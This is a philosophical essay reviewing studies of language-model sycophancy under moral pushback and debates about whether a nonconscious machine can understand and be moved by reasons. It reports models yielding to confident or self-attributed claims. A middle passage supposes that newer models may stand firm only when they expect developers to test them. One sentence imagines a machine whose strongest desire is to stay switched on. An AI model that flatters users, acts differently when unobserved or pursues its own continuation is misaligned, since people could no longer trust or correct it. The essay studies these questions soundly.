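*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) compared several kinds of rebuttal. Models accepted a rebuttal more often when it contained more reasoning, even if flawed. This could mean they were weighing the argument, but badly. However, a casual, confident rebuttal with no reasoning changed the answer 84.5% of the time on average, compared with 56.1% for a fully argued one. Nearly all the models were also more likely to accept an argument when a user gave it as a reply than when they compared the two positions as a neutral judge. The reasons were the same in both cases, so the models must have been responding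 partly to the fact that someone was disagreeing with them.

Even asking "Are you sure?" can be useful if it makes the model check its work. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested small models on multiple-choice questions, challenging their answers once without giving any information. When the models had too little space to finish reasoning, abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones were linked, and suppressing one suppressed the other. With more space, the two were no longer linked, and in most settings the models corrected wrong answers more than they abandoned right ones. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, was also told not to change its answer without a reason. With short replies, this made no measurable difference. The model abandoned right answers 7.3% of the time with the instruction and 7.9% without it, and corrected wrong ones 14.2% of the time with it and 13.4% without.

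Moral questions are harder to test because people disagree about the right answers. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, treated the labels in an existing collection of moral questions as the right answers. They told nine models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without saying why. Across 972,000 responses to factual and moral questions, they compared how often these endorsements corrected a wrong answer with how often they made a right one wrong. On factual questions, the strongest endorsements corrected 40.2% of wrong answers and made 31.8% of right ones wrong. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%.

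Kim and Flanigan conclude that models yield to moral pressure regardless of its direction, but their data support a weaker conclusion, that over a third of moral answers changed when someone endorsed the other answer. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the moral labels 50.3% of the time, about what chance would produce on two-way questions. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, it cannot distinguish a "helpful" endorsement from a "misleading" one, because both favor the answer it did not choose. It would switch at about the same rate for both kinds, however carefully it reasoned. Asking the models to reason briefly first raised both rates to about 51%, and in a sample of the moral cases where a model gave in, the reasoning usually incorporated the endorsement.

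*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) avoided the problem of labels by measuring each model against its own earlier view. Eight models placed themselves on a seven-point scale for each of 78 moral dilemmas, then read an argument for a different position. The models moved 30–50% of the way toward that position when it was one or two points away, but only 7–24% when it was four or more points away. Differences in how persuasive the arguments were did not explain this.

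It can be reasonable to resist a view far from one's own, since someone who is confident that an act is wrong can fairly ask for a better argument before calling it right. Wang and Koch's second finding is harder to justify. They gave models positions the models had not taken and varied whose positions they were said to be. GPT-4o favoured a position 91% of the time when told it was its own previous answer, 44% when told it was the user's, and 17% when told it was another AI's, although the content was identical. Newer models were much less easily swayed. GPT-5.4, for example, adopted only 12% of the positions presented as its own earlier answers.

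In a third experiment, three other copies of the model argued for positions that the researchers had assigned. When all three opposed the model's original view, the two less capable models abandoned it 91.5% of the time, and the five more capable ones did so 41.5% of the time. Wang and Koch stress that closeness, ownership and headcount are not evidence. Headcount can be evidence when people have made up their minds independently, but these copies were arguing for assigned positions.

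Other researchers have tried to isolate the effect of reasons. *BASIL* (2025) uses invented facts that should change a moral judgment. For example, learning that Anna supports three children and cannot take any more days off work should make it more likely that her action was acceptable. If a model changed its judgment just as much after hearing only the user's opinion, it would not be weighing evidence. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three kinds of persuasion: arguments about consequences, appeals to authority and emotional manipulation. Susceptibility to the arguments differed by a factor of two between models with more stable and less stable reasoning, but the difference was negligible for authority (1.05) and small for emotion (1.21). So the arguments seem to have engaged with the models' reasoning in a way that the appeals to authority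 did not. However, all three were attacks rather than honest attempts to correct the model.

A model's changed verdict can be hard to interpret. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) separates edits that leave the substance of a dilemma unchanged from edits that add something, such as the narrator's admission that he has behaved like this before. Superficial rewording made almost no difference. When an added admission changes the verdict, the model may have been swayed by rhetoric, or it may have responded sensibly to a new fact about the narrator.

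### Noticing what matters

A model must identify the morally relevant reasons in a situation before it can weigh them well. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave twelve short moral scenarios from earlier research to members of the public and to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A separate group of 590 people compared the responses in pairs. Four of the six models did better than the public at identifying what mattered morally.

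Published scenarios make it easy to pick out what matters, because they leave out almost everything else. The researchers therefore wrote twelve new scenarios, removed morally loaded words and hid the important features among irrelevant details. This time 586 people judged the responses. Three models did worse than the public at picking out what mattered, and the other three did about as well.

The gaps were modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest of the language models, scored 0.35 below the public. Under the Bradley–Terry model that Kilov and colleagues used, this means that a judge would prefer its answer to the public's about 41% of the time. The public also had an advantage, because the researchers picked the best of several public answers for each scenario. Professional philosophers did no better than the public. Either philosophical training does not help people notice what matters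 in everyday cases, or the judges could not tell when it had helped.

A year later, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) got a more optimistic result with eight newer models and 1,000 cases in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a case, then asked again after adding irrelevant details, an unrelated emotional story or an old chat. A separate program scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for their lists from unrelated cases. A much smaller model did far worse, so the measure could detect failure.

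The researchers warn that a model could look stable by giving the same generic answer every time. Comparing its answers to unrelated cases can help detect this, because such a model would give similar lists there too, but it wouldn't catch a model that consistently overlooked the same thing. One project asked people which answer was better, while the other checked whether answers stayed the same. Because the two measured different abilities, they don't establish that models improved between 2025 and 2026.

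Scores also depend on how researchers word the questions and mark the answers. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that ambiguous wording and incomplete marking schemes account for some poor results, and that models possess a good deal of moral knowledge. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), however, found that changes in context often moved models' judgments in the same direction as people's but by very different amounts. It suggests that the models may have been reacting to striking language.

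All this work concerns what models write about a case when asked. So Semler's chatbot, which could identify a broken promise when asked but missed one in mid-conversation, might do well on both of Kilov's tests.

### Silent victims, unfair complaints and nobody watching

The tests described earlier vary who complains, whether the complaint is fair and who is watching. The experiments on language models cover them unevenly.

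Some of Parikh's scenes come close to the test of the silent victim. One user wants a reference letter signed with a former manager's name, and says that she agreed but is not answering. Another wants five fake customer reviews. The users plead, but the manager and the customers who would read the reviews are not in the conversation. A model that responded only to the pleading would write the letter, but many models refuse. However, a model trained to follow a rule against forgery would also refuse, without any regard for the manager. To tell whether a refusal came from such a rule or from regard for her, an experimenter would have to keep the request the same and change what was at stake for her, for instance by showing the model a message in which she agreed. None of the experiments described here does this.

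Yang and colleagues' wrong answers and Parikh's scenes include only unjustified complaints for the test of unjustified reactions. *Room to Reconsider* also includes justified ones, because the same challenge sometimes follows a right answer and sometimes a mistake. Its models partly passed the test, on multiple-choice questions. Kim and Flanigan's study is the best attempt at the test with moral complaints, but its labels weaken it. A better version would use cases as clear as that of the brothers and the pocket money, where most people would agree about who is in the right.

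In every pushback experiment someone reads each reply, and no condition gives the model good reason to believe otherwise, so the experiments don't test what models do when nobody is watching. This matters more now that developers know about sycophancy. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would test for it before release, and a developer who trains a model to do well on such tests rewards it for standing firm. The decline that Parikh found in newer models could therefore mean that they care less about pleasing the user, or that they have learned to please the developers who test them. Researchers could try to tell these explanations apart by giving a model long tasks to do alone, where it can cut corners at a stranger's expense and has no reason to think anyone will check.

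### Can an algorithm be persuaded?

Véliz's 2021 claim that an algorithm cannot be persuaded by reasons was fair for the hiring algorithms and similar systems she was writing about. Those programs had no way of taking in a rejected applicant's explanation for a gap in his employment history. A language model screening the same applications could read his explanation and change its recommendation. If being persuaded only means changing one's answer because of what somebody says, algorithms can now be persuaded, sometimes much too easily.

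Véliz could reply that being persuaded by a reason means changing one's mind because the reason is a good one. Some of the evidence supports her. Flawed arguments swayed the models, confident assertions swayed them even more, and GPT-4o gave a view far more weight when it came with the word "your". But people are also swayed by confidence and by what they think they said earlier, and Wang and Koch designed their experiments around well-known findings about human psychology. If a confident witness once fooled a juror, we wouldn't conclude that she can't respond to reasons. We would begin to doubt that she can if good and bad arguments always swayed her equally, and on factual questions they don't sway the better models equally. None of these experiments has yet compared good and bad arguments on moral questions in a way that would settle whether the same is true there.

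Some sceptics think no such result could be enough. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, accept that current systems process feedback and adjust their behaviour, but argue that these systems cannot examine and revise their own basic values, because training imposed those values from outside. They compare these systems to people who grew up under severe oppression and never learned to question what it taught them. Their argument does not depend on these systems lacking consciousness, and they think a future system might have a limited form of moral agency without being conscious.

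Lu (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Meta-ethics and AI*. A military drone that learns in simulation to avoid killing medics has found a way to earn more points, which Lu says is not moral reflection. To have an ethics of its own, he argues, a system would have to work out moral principles for itself, intend to follow them, and revise them when it found them inconsistent. Lu defines these abilities by what the system does and leaves open whether full moral responsibility would also require consciousness. He draws an analogy with AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players at Go and found strategies that professionals then studied. Observers credited AlphaGo with insight into the game, though they had not said the same of the chess computer Deep Blue. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and we have no comparable way to tell when a machine has discovered a better moral principle.

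Both arguments set a high standard for persuasion. When the woman tells a man on the bus that he is standing on her foot, he already thinks that hurting people is bad, and he learns that he is doing it. He doesn't have to revise his basic values. Most moral persuasion is like this, and a system that could never question its values might still be open to it. The sceptics' point matters more when the values are wrong. If training had taught a model that some people's pain did not count, it might have no reason to reconsider when they protested.

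Persuading the machine within a conversation also doesn't change its weights. A man with severe amnesia can accept at lunch that he owes his sister an apology and need persuading again at dinner, but it would be odd to say that he was never persuaded. Still, unless someone saves a note of the conversation or trains the machine on it, the woman may have to explain about her foot every morning, even though the machine agrees with her each time.

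## Can a system that feels nothing understand why a reaction matters?

A machine may agree every morning to get off the woman's foot without understanding why it should. Véliz argues that a machine that feels nothing could never understand this, while Semler argues that it could, because a being can learn what it needs to know about pain without having felt it. Both are talking about moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong well enough to explain it and apply it to new cases.

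### The argument from experience

Véliz does not number the steps of her argument, but applied to the foot it runs roughly like this:

1. An agent responds to a moral reason only if it understands that reason.
2. The woman's reason is that the zombie is hurting her, so the zombie must understand what it means to inflict pain.
3. Nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain or something like it.
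4. The zombie has never felt anything.
5. So the zombie does not understand the woman's reason, and when it steps off her foot it is not responding to that reason.

Her verdict on the case is more cautious than step 5. She writes only that it is "unclear" whether we should say that the zombie is responding to the woman's reason. By the end of the paper she drops this caution and claims that only beings who can feel pain and pleasure understand what it means to cause them, and that only beings with this understanding can be moral agents. These claims require step 3 to hold without exception.

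Even if Véliz's argument works, it covers less than she wants. People object to plenty of things that don't hurt. If the woman had said "You promised to wait outside", the zombie would need to understand promises, and Semler thinks someone can have the concept of a promise without knowing how a broken one feels. Semler thinks concepts such as equality and democracy have even less to do with experience. Véliz could reply that promises matter only because creatures with feelings care about them. But then her case would rest mostly on a general theory of what matters, rather than on the example of the foot.

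Véliz concedes that we need not have felt every kind of pain to empathise with others. Someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour and want to relieve her pain. Véliz says it is enough to have a sense of what pleasure and pain are like, although people whose experiences are closer to ours usually find it easier to empathise with us.

She has to concede this, since otherwise hardly anyone would understand anyone else. But the concession makes step 3 harder to defend. A man whose worst injury is a stubbed toe meets her requirement, so he has the experience he needs to understand why torture is wrong. A zombie obstetrician might have attended ten thousand births and be able to tell from a patient's breathing how bad the pain is, but she would not meet the requirement. A defense of step 3 has to explain what the stubbed toe gives the man that the obstetrician lacks.

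Perhaps it gives him a sample of pain, so he can think of torture as something similar but far worse. The zombie obstetrician has no such sample to start from, but she knows very well what people will give up to escape pain and how long they dread it afterwards. So the dispute is about whether someone who knew all this, but had never felt pain, would still be missing part of the reason why pain matters.

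### Knowing about pain without feeling it

Semler distinguishes two concepts of pain. We get the first-person concept from being in pain, and we use the third-person concept when we think about pain in general or in somebody else. When the man on the bus hears that he is hurting the woman, he thinks about her pain without feeling her foot throb. Semler argues that a nonconscious agent could do the same. It could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. She thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations and how to fulfil them.

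Semler also notes that a person can have a concept of sandpaper without ever having touched any. Pain is a harder case because how it feels matters so much, but she argues that the concept of pain includes more than the feeling. She also uses the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about the world but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees red, but Semler points out that they all seem to assume she already has the concept of red.

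This is a good answer to anyone who says that a zombie has no concept of pain at all. Véliz could accept it and still say that what Mary lacks is what matters in the case of pain. With a suitable instrument, Mary could stop at traffic lights as reliably as anyone, because how red looks makes no difference to road safety. But pain is bad largely because of how it feels. Mary is also a poor stand-in for a zombie because she has seen black, white and grey. She is more like the person who has never given birth than a being with no experiences.

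Semler finds a better reply in the work of Lidal Dror, a philosopher who asks whether oppressed people understand oppression better than others do. Dror grants that an outsider may not know exactly what an oppressed person's pain feels like, but thinks what really matters is that the person was hurt, and perhaps how much. The same reasoning applies to the woman's foot. Her pain is bad because of how it feels, but knowing that it feels awful is enough for the machine to see that it is bad and to understand why she is asking it to move.

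Semler supports this with cases where people understand what they have never felt. We have almost no idea what it is like for an octopus to suffer, but we can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. A man can understand why it matters how colleagues treat women at work, and denying this would give him an excuse. Her example of Mel is meant to show how little our own experience helps. Mel has been sad but never depressed, and if she claimed that her sadness let her understand depression, a depressed person could fairly object.

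All of these people are conscious, and the octopus's defenders may be reasoning from their own experience of being hurt that its pain must be something like theirs. Semler recognises the objection this raises, that understanding requires at least a "kernel" of experience. She replies that anyone who makes it must explain why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad, and why having felt one bad thing should help a person understand the rest of morality.

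The example of Mel supports Véliz's argument less than she thinks. Mel's friend objects that Mel claims to understand more than she does, but Mel may still understand something. The friend might still rather talk to Mel than to someone who had never been unhappy. Véliz could explain that preference easily, because on her view understanding improves as experiences become more alike. The octopus is a harder case for her. Its experience may be so unlike ours that we can learn very little about it from our own pain, yet we seem to understand perfectly well why we shouldn't hurt it.

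### Six abilities

The answer depends largely on what counts as understanding. Semler borrows an account from the philosopher Alison Hills, who lists six abilities a person needs to understand why something is so. In the case of the foot, the conclusion is that the machine should get off the woman's foot, and the reason is that it is hurting her. Some of the abilities involve a similar case, so suppose the machine also has a door that is closing on a boy's fingers.

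| Ability | What the machine would do |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | The woman explains that its weight is hurting her, and it sees that leaning on that leg would make things worse |
| Explain the conclusion in its own words | It tells a passer-by that it moved because it was causing her pain and could easily stand somewhere else |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | It learns that it is hurting her, and works out that it should get off before anyone asks it to |
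| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | It learns that the door is hurting the boy, and concludes that it should open the door |
| Give the right reason for the conclusion | Someone shouts "Get off her foot!", and it identifies her pain as the reason, rather than the shouting |
| Give the right reason for a similar conclusion | Someone tells it to open the door, and it explains that the door is crushing the boy's fingers |

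Semler argues that none of these abilities requires consciousness, since they are abilities to reason and apply moral concepts. A zombie would have them all, because it can do whatever the person it duplicates can do.

The list is still demanding. A machine that has only learned that complaints lower its score might get off the foot, but it could not explain why it should. Language models can write explanations like those in the table, but this doesn't quite show that they have the abilities, because a model has to draw its conclusion from the reason it gives. GPT-4o favoured a moral position partly because Wang and Koch had described it as the model's own. An explanation that cited only the position's merits would have left out part of the reason for its choice.

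Paulina Sliwa, another philosopher, objects that accounts like this confuse understanding with the ability to put it into words. A child who watches a teacher humiliate a classmate may know very well that it is wrong but be unable to say why. Sliwa also thinks that our feelings give us a fuller grasp of what makes an act wrong, but she allows that people can reach moral understanding in other ways too. A nonconscious agent would have to rely on those other ways, and its understanding might be less rich than ours, but Semler uses Sliwa's point to argue that it could still be enough for moral agency.

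A more radical critic would say that a system could pass every test in the table and understand nothing. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a book of rules for answering notes written in Chinese. His replies make sense to the people outside, but he has no idea what they mean. Semler accepts that there could be a moral version, in which the rules lead the man to respond correctly to moral reasons he doesn't understand. If a note described the machine on the woman's foot, he could send back an excellent explanation of why it should move.

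The man in Searle's Chinese room is conscious and has presumably felt pain, so a lack of experience can't be why he doesn't understand Chinese. The thought experiment may show that giving good answers is not enough for understanding, but it gives us no reason to think that adding feeling would be necessary.

### Grasping "wrong"

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argued in 2016 that moral emotions are necessary for understanding wrongness. He compared someone without them to a blind woman who has a device that gives her the frequency of light from anything she touches. She can work out most of what sighted people infer from colours. But some colours make people feel happy, tired or calm, and Rodogno thinks she cannot grasp these connections because they depend on how the colours look. In the same way, he argues, a being that never felt moral emotions would miss part of what "wrong" means.

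Semler thinks it is far too strict to say that the blind woman lacks the concept of red because she can't make a few inferences. She may be able to make them anyway. She can learn that blue calms people and study what it does to their brains, and she might guess that people associate red with anger because fire and blood are red. Rodogno also argues that we need emotions to acquire the concept of wrongness. Semler agrees that emotions are important in human learning, but she thinks a different kind of agent might learn from examples or definitions instead.

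Her reply works for the question of having the concept, but the blind woman still depends on sighted people in a way that they do not depend on her. If a decorator mixes a new shade, sighted people can look at it and say it is restful, whereas she has to ask them or reason from shades they have already described. A machine without moral emotions might have the same trouble with a new way of treating people badly. Someone treated that way may feel insulted at once but need weeks to work out why. The machine would have to reason from cases it knew or wait for somebody to object.

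A system that feels nothing would be slow to notice some wrongs, although it could still understand them once somebody had explained them. But feelings also lead people to see wrongs where there are none. Many people have been sincerely indignant at the sight of an interracial couple, and a machine that had to ask what harm the couple was doing would have judged the situation better than they did.

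### Levy's zombies

In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), the philosopher Neil Levy argued that access consciousness is the only kind that moral responsibility requires. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, Levy thinks that people are responsible for an action only if they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral significance. One of his examples is Kenneth Parks, who drove several miles and stabbed his mother-in-law while sleepwalking. Levy adopts the theory that a mental state is conscious when the mind broadcasts it to all its subsystems, which allows a person to check what he is about to do against his long-term values. Parks could not do this, so Levy does not hold him responsible. This explanation depends on where information goes in the mind, not on how anything feels.

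Levy also had a short argument about zombies, which Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, reconstructs and criticises. Zombies can do everything we can do, including deliberating and controlling themselves. We can do whatever is sufficient for moral responsibility. So zombies can do it too, and since they have no phenomenal consciousness, responsibility doesn't require any. (Levy doubts that anyone is ever responsible, for separate reasons to do with luck. His argument here is about what responsibility would take.)

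Madva replies that Levy has assumed what he needed to prove, because it is not obvious that zombies can do everything we can. Madva follows P. F. Strawson, who placed attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness at the centre of moral responsibility. If these attitudes partly consist of feelings, a zombie that says "I forgive you" has not done what a person does by saying the same words.

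Madva illustrates this with Zed, an ordinary man who suffers from "inzombia". During brief bouts, he has no experiences but behaves exactly as usual. Suppose Zed tearfully tells you, after years of estrangement, how sorry he is, and you later learn he was having a bout at the time. Madva suspects that you would feel cheated and might want to have the conversation again. He also doubts that Zed apologised at all.

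Many readers will share this reaction, but Zed lacked sorrow, not an understanding of pain. He has felt plenty of pain between bouts, so he passes Véliz's test. The kind of action also matters. If Zed had stepped off your foot during a bout, you probably wouldn't object that he felt nothing as he did it. We may want an apology to express an emotion, but we mostly want a person who is standing on our foot to notice that it hurts and move for that reason.

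Madva's other character, Vera, behaves normally, but her moral feelings are reversed, so blame feels pleasant and praise stings. He thinks we should resent her less than other people when she behaves badly and admire her more when she behaves well, which would mean that feelings affect how responsible someone is. He admits that she is hard to imagine, since people generally pursue what feels good and avoid what feels bad. Another explanation for our leniency is that Vera has to act against her feelings to do the right thing, and we make allowances for people who find something unusually hard. A zombie has no feelings to resist, so we can't assume that it deserves the same allowances.

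He also doubts, as Véliz does, that zombies could understand other people's feelings. He asks how a zombie could be to blame for hurting his feelings if it doesn't understand what feelings are, and whether it could even understand what a reason is without knowing what it is like to take something as one. Semler's third-person concept of pain suggests an answer to his question about feelings. On reasons, she gives the example of an agent that picks up the phone because it believes its friend is calling to chat. The call counts in favour of picking up, and she doesn't think the agent also needs to feel anything.

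Madva then uses some of Levy's own writing on the brain against him. Levy had argued that emotion is indispensable to reasoning because it makes a few options stand out from an unmanageable number. Madva accepts that a zombie might have unfelt signals that did the same job, but he doubts that they would have the same moral significance. He points out that search engines also narrow our options, and nobody seriously thinks they deserve gratitude for it. But a search engine lacks almost everything else that a zombie has, such as the ability to explain why it shouldn't stand on people. We can therefore infer little from our indifference to search engines about how we should regard zombies.

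Madva does not claim to have refuted Levy. He thinks both of them end up relying on intuitions the other side doesn't share, and he doubts that anyone can settle the matter without relying on such intuitions. Levy thinks consciousness can't matter because a zombie gets along just as well without it. His opponents think consciousness obviously matters, and so conclude that a zombie can't really be doing the same things.

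### Taking people's word for it

A machine that feels nothing would have to learn about pain from the people who feel it. Does it understand why hurting them is wrong, or does it only take their word for it? Philosophers have a similar worry about people. Gudmunsen discusses Hills's example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she trusts and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Philosophers call this moral deference, and many think something is amiss here even if the friend is right.

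They disagree about what the problem is. Hills thinks that Eleanor lacks moral understanding. If she doesn't know why eating meat is wrong, she may fail to see that eating chicken is wrong too. Others say that a belief she takes from someone else does not express her own character, or that it is too hard to tell whose moral judgment deserves so much trust.

Gudmunsen argues that many AI systems defer. A system that learns from supervisors' positive and negative feedback treats something as right because the supervisors approved of it. He considers systems that learn from large collections of human writing, such as language models, more borderline. He holds that his Moral Decision Machine has moral understanding even though it defers, because it responds adequately to moral reasons. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that the machine might not be able to identify or understand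 the reasons it acts on. By Hills's standard, the earlier remark is closer to the truth, because the machine can repeat an explanation that somebody once gave but does not itself draw the conclusion from the reason.

When the woman says "That hurts", however, she is reporting a fact about her foot, which she can know much better than the machine can, and not giving moral testimony. Critics of moral deference don't object to accepting facts from others. Nobody thinks a doctor gives up her moral judgment when she believes a patient about where it hurts. The machine would be deferring on a moral question only if it also took somebody's word that the woman's pain is a reason to move.

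It may well have learned that from people, but children learn from people too. The critics don't object when children form moral beliefs on their parents' say-so. Children can later come to understand what they were told, and a machine might do the same. Suppose its trainers penalised it for treading on people's feet, but only when the people complained. If it worked out that treading on the foot of a man who can't speak is wrong for the same reason, it would have gone beyond anything they had rewarded. That would be evidence that it understood, and telling the trainers that they had been overlooking him would be better evidence. Eleanor could do something similar by asking her friend about chicken.

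Véliz could object that the machine will always have to trust people who have felt pain when they say it is bad, whereas a child finds this out by falling over. That is a real difference, but what the child learns from falling over is that pain is bad for her. She still has to learn that other children's pain gives her a reason not to push them, and some people who know exactly how much pain hurts never learn this. The machine would have to accept, on the strength of an enormous amount of consistent testimony, that pain is awful for those who feel it. It would then have to learn, as the child does, that other people's pain gives it a reason not to hurt them.

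### Who has to prove what?

Semler says she may not have proved that moral agency is possible without consciousness, but that she has shifted the burden of proof to those who deny it. Gudmunsen likewise puts the burden on those who say artificial agents could never respond adequately to moral reasons. Ordinary opinion favors their opponents. Madva cites a 2015 study by Joshua Shepherd, who asked people to imagine machines that acted just like humans but had no conscious sensations. They tended to say that such machines would not be morally responsible for behaving badly. But Shepherd asked about responsibility, and people might think that a machine understood what it had done and still not blame it.

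It seems fairest to ask each side to support its own claim. Véliz says that no being without experience could understand why it is wrong to hurt someone. That is a claim about every possible being, so she needs more than the fact that humans usually draw on their own pain when they think about other people's. In particular, she needs to explain why having stubbed a toe is enough for this understanding. Semler says that a being without experience could understand it, because nothing that understanding involves requires experience. Her argument therefore depends on Hills's list of what understanding involves, and Véliz could reply that the list leaves out the most important part.

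Semler also admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is somewhat speculative. The lack of an example does little to weaken her claim if she means only that the idea of moral understanding doesn't require experience. Every being we know of that understands morality also has a body made of cells and had a childhood, and we don't conclude that understanding requires either.

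Building a machine with all six abilities might not settle the matter. Véliz could deny that it understood anything, and other critics could say that it must be conscious. Only people who already agreed with Semler about what understanding is would accept it as the missing example. Patients who have never felt pain offer only a partial test, because they have had many other experiences.

The admission is a bigger problem for the claim that anyone could build such a machine. Experience might be the only practical way to acquire the abilities on Hills's list, even if the list doesn't mention it. The zombie isn't evidence against this, because philosophers simply stipulate that it has those abilities. If language models are not conscious, they are some evidence that a system can acquire some of the abilities without experience. But they learned to write about pain from people who had felt it,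 so a critic could say that their understanding is borrowed, much as a company borrows its agency from its members. The man who has only ever stubbed his toe also learned most of what he knows about torture from other people.

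## Can a system be moved by another person's claim without feeling anything?

A man can understand why he should get off someone's foot and still have no inclination to do it. The same could be true of a machine that has learned from people why pain matters. Something still has to motivate it to act, and some philosophers think only feeling can do that.

### Hume's challenge

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that beliefs never move us on their own. The belief that there is water in the next room will lead you there only if you want a drink. Hume even thought it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. On this view, a machine could know that it was hurting the woman and stay on her foot without making a mistake in reasoning.

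Véliz makes a similar argument about machines. She claims that something that does not feel cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. An algorithm's "values" would be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. People, she thinks, are motivated by imagining the pleasure or pain their actions might cause.

Hume supports only part of this. He held that action needs a passion as well as a belief, but Véliz also needs the claim that a passion has to be felt. Hume treated passions as things we feel, but he noticed that some, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel, and often mistake them for reason. If we recognise kindness mostly by what it makes people do, we have reason to ask whether something could have the same effects without anyone feeling it.

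### Wanting without feeling

Semler thinks a system could be moved by another person's claim without feeling anything. She relies on an account of desire, popular among Hume's modern followers, that defines a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. In her example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and wanting it doesn't feel like anything to her. Someone might object that feeling is still involved, because Thea wants the marker to share her knowledge, and perhaps wants to share it because doing so is fulfilling. Semler replies that Thea isn't feeling fulfilled when she reaches for the marker, so it is unclear why that feeling should be part of wanting it.

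The main rival account ties desire to pleasure. Semler objects that if getting what we want causes pleasure, then the pleasure must be separate from the desire. But this doesn't rule out the version in *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026), in which a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure when we seem to be getting what we want. A glass is fragile because it is disposed to shatter, even though the shattering is a separate event. On this version, a nonconscious system has no desires. *Artificial Persons* also describes another account, in which to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. On that account, a nonconscious system might have many desires.

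The second version is incomplete, since a river is disposed to reach the sea but doesn't want to. A desire combines with beliefs, so it should lead to different actions when the beliefs change. Suppose a machine wants the woman to be free of pain. It will get off her foot if it believes its weight is hurting her, and fetch a doctor if it believes the foot is broken. If it believes it is holding up a beam that would otherwise fall on her, it will stay where it is and call for help. We could predict all of this if we knew what the machine wanted and believed, and making such predictions is much of what we use the word "desire" for.

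Semler argues that a nonconscious agent could want other people to fare well. She suggests that it might have more such desires than selfish ones, because it would get no pleasure from getting what it wanted. But this assumes that selfishness depends on pleasure. An engineer could build a machine that felt no pleasure but whose strongest desire was to stay switched on.

She also points out that most philosophers reject the idea that people help others only to feel good or to avoid feeling guilty. Some people help because somebody needs help. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks we always act for the sake of our feelings, but Véliz could accept it. Terror may be what makes a father dive into a river to save his daughter, even though he isn't trying to relieve it.

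Véliz says that an agent that responds to reasons must "feel the pull" of them. Semler asks us to imagine learning that someone had made a long series of sensible moral decisions, adapting to each new situation, without feelings influencing any of them. We would be surprised, but we wouldn't conclude that she had been ignoring the reasons. This seems right, and it suggests that the father's terror matters to the rescue because of what it makes him do, and that something unfelt might make a machine do the same.

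### Would it care?

Wanting someone to be well may still not be the same as caring about her. Semler concedes that a nonconscious agent would not care about others in the sense of imagining how they might feel and being moved by that. Semler may be conceding more than she needs to. A machine with cognitive empathy can represent how the woman would feel if it shifted its weight, and decide for that reason not to, even though it feels nothing itself.

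The philosopher David Shoemaker thinks that a system without feelings cannot be moved by another person's claim. In his view, to care about something is to feel pleased when it does well and distressed when it does badly. To a creature with no feelings, no option would matter more than any other.

Shoemaker's claim is false if "flat" means that the creature would have no way to choose. A chess program scores its possible moves and plays the best one, and a zombie would choose its lunch as decisively as a conscious person would. The claim is more plausible if it means that nothing would matter to the creature, however firmly it chose. The chess program selects moves that help it win, but it is hard to believe that losing is bad for it.

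It is also hard to refute Shoemaker by pointing to people who care without feeling much. A mother who gets up at four in the morning to feed her baby may feel only tired. Shoemaker can say that she is still prone to the right emotions, because she would be frantic if the baby stopped breathing. A nonconscious system would never feel frantic, but it could drop everything else, try whatever might help and stay on the task.

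People who value others usually feel affection for them, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a system could value others without it, by reliably giving weight to their flourishing for their sake. They add that philosophers disagree about whether even emotions have to be felt. The Stoics thought that to have an emotion is to accept a judgment about what is good or bad. Martha Nussbaum, who was influenced by them, remarks in passing that gods without bodies could care deeply about something because of their thoughts and intentions.

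They also consider the worry that such a system would have no feelings about anything, so nothing it achieved could be good for it. One of their replies is that an agent is the authority on its own good, so it would be paternalistic to tell a system that its goals can't be good for it because it feels nothing. This is a weak answer to Shoemaker. We defer to people about their own lives largely because their lives matter to them, and he doubts that anything matters to the machine.

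But the woman wants the machine to get off her foot because she is in pain, not because moving would be good for the machine. She would expect no more from the man on the bus, a stranger with no emotional tie to her fortunes. So even if Shoemaker is right about caring, a system might be moved by her pain without caring about her in his sense.

### Acting on principle

Immanuel Kant's answer differed from Hume's. In the *Groundwork*, he described a man so overcome by grief that he no longer feels sympathy for others. The man helps someone anyway, purely because it is his duty, and Kant thought that only then did his kindness have genuine moral worth. If a man can act from duty after losing his sympathy, perhaps a machine that never had any could do so too.

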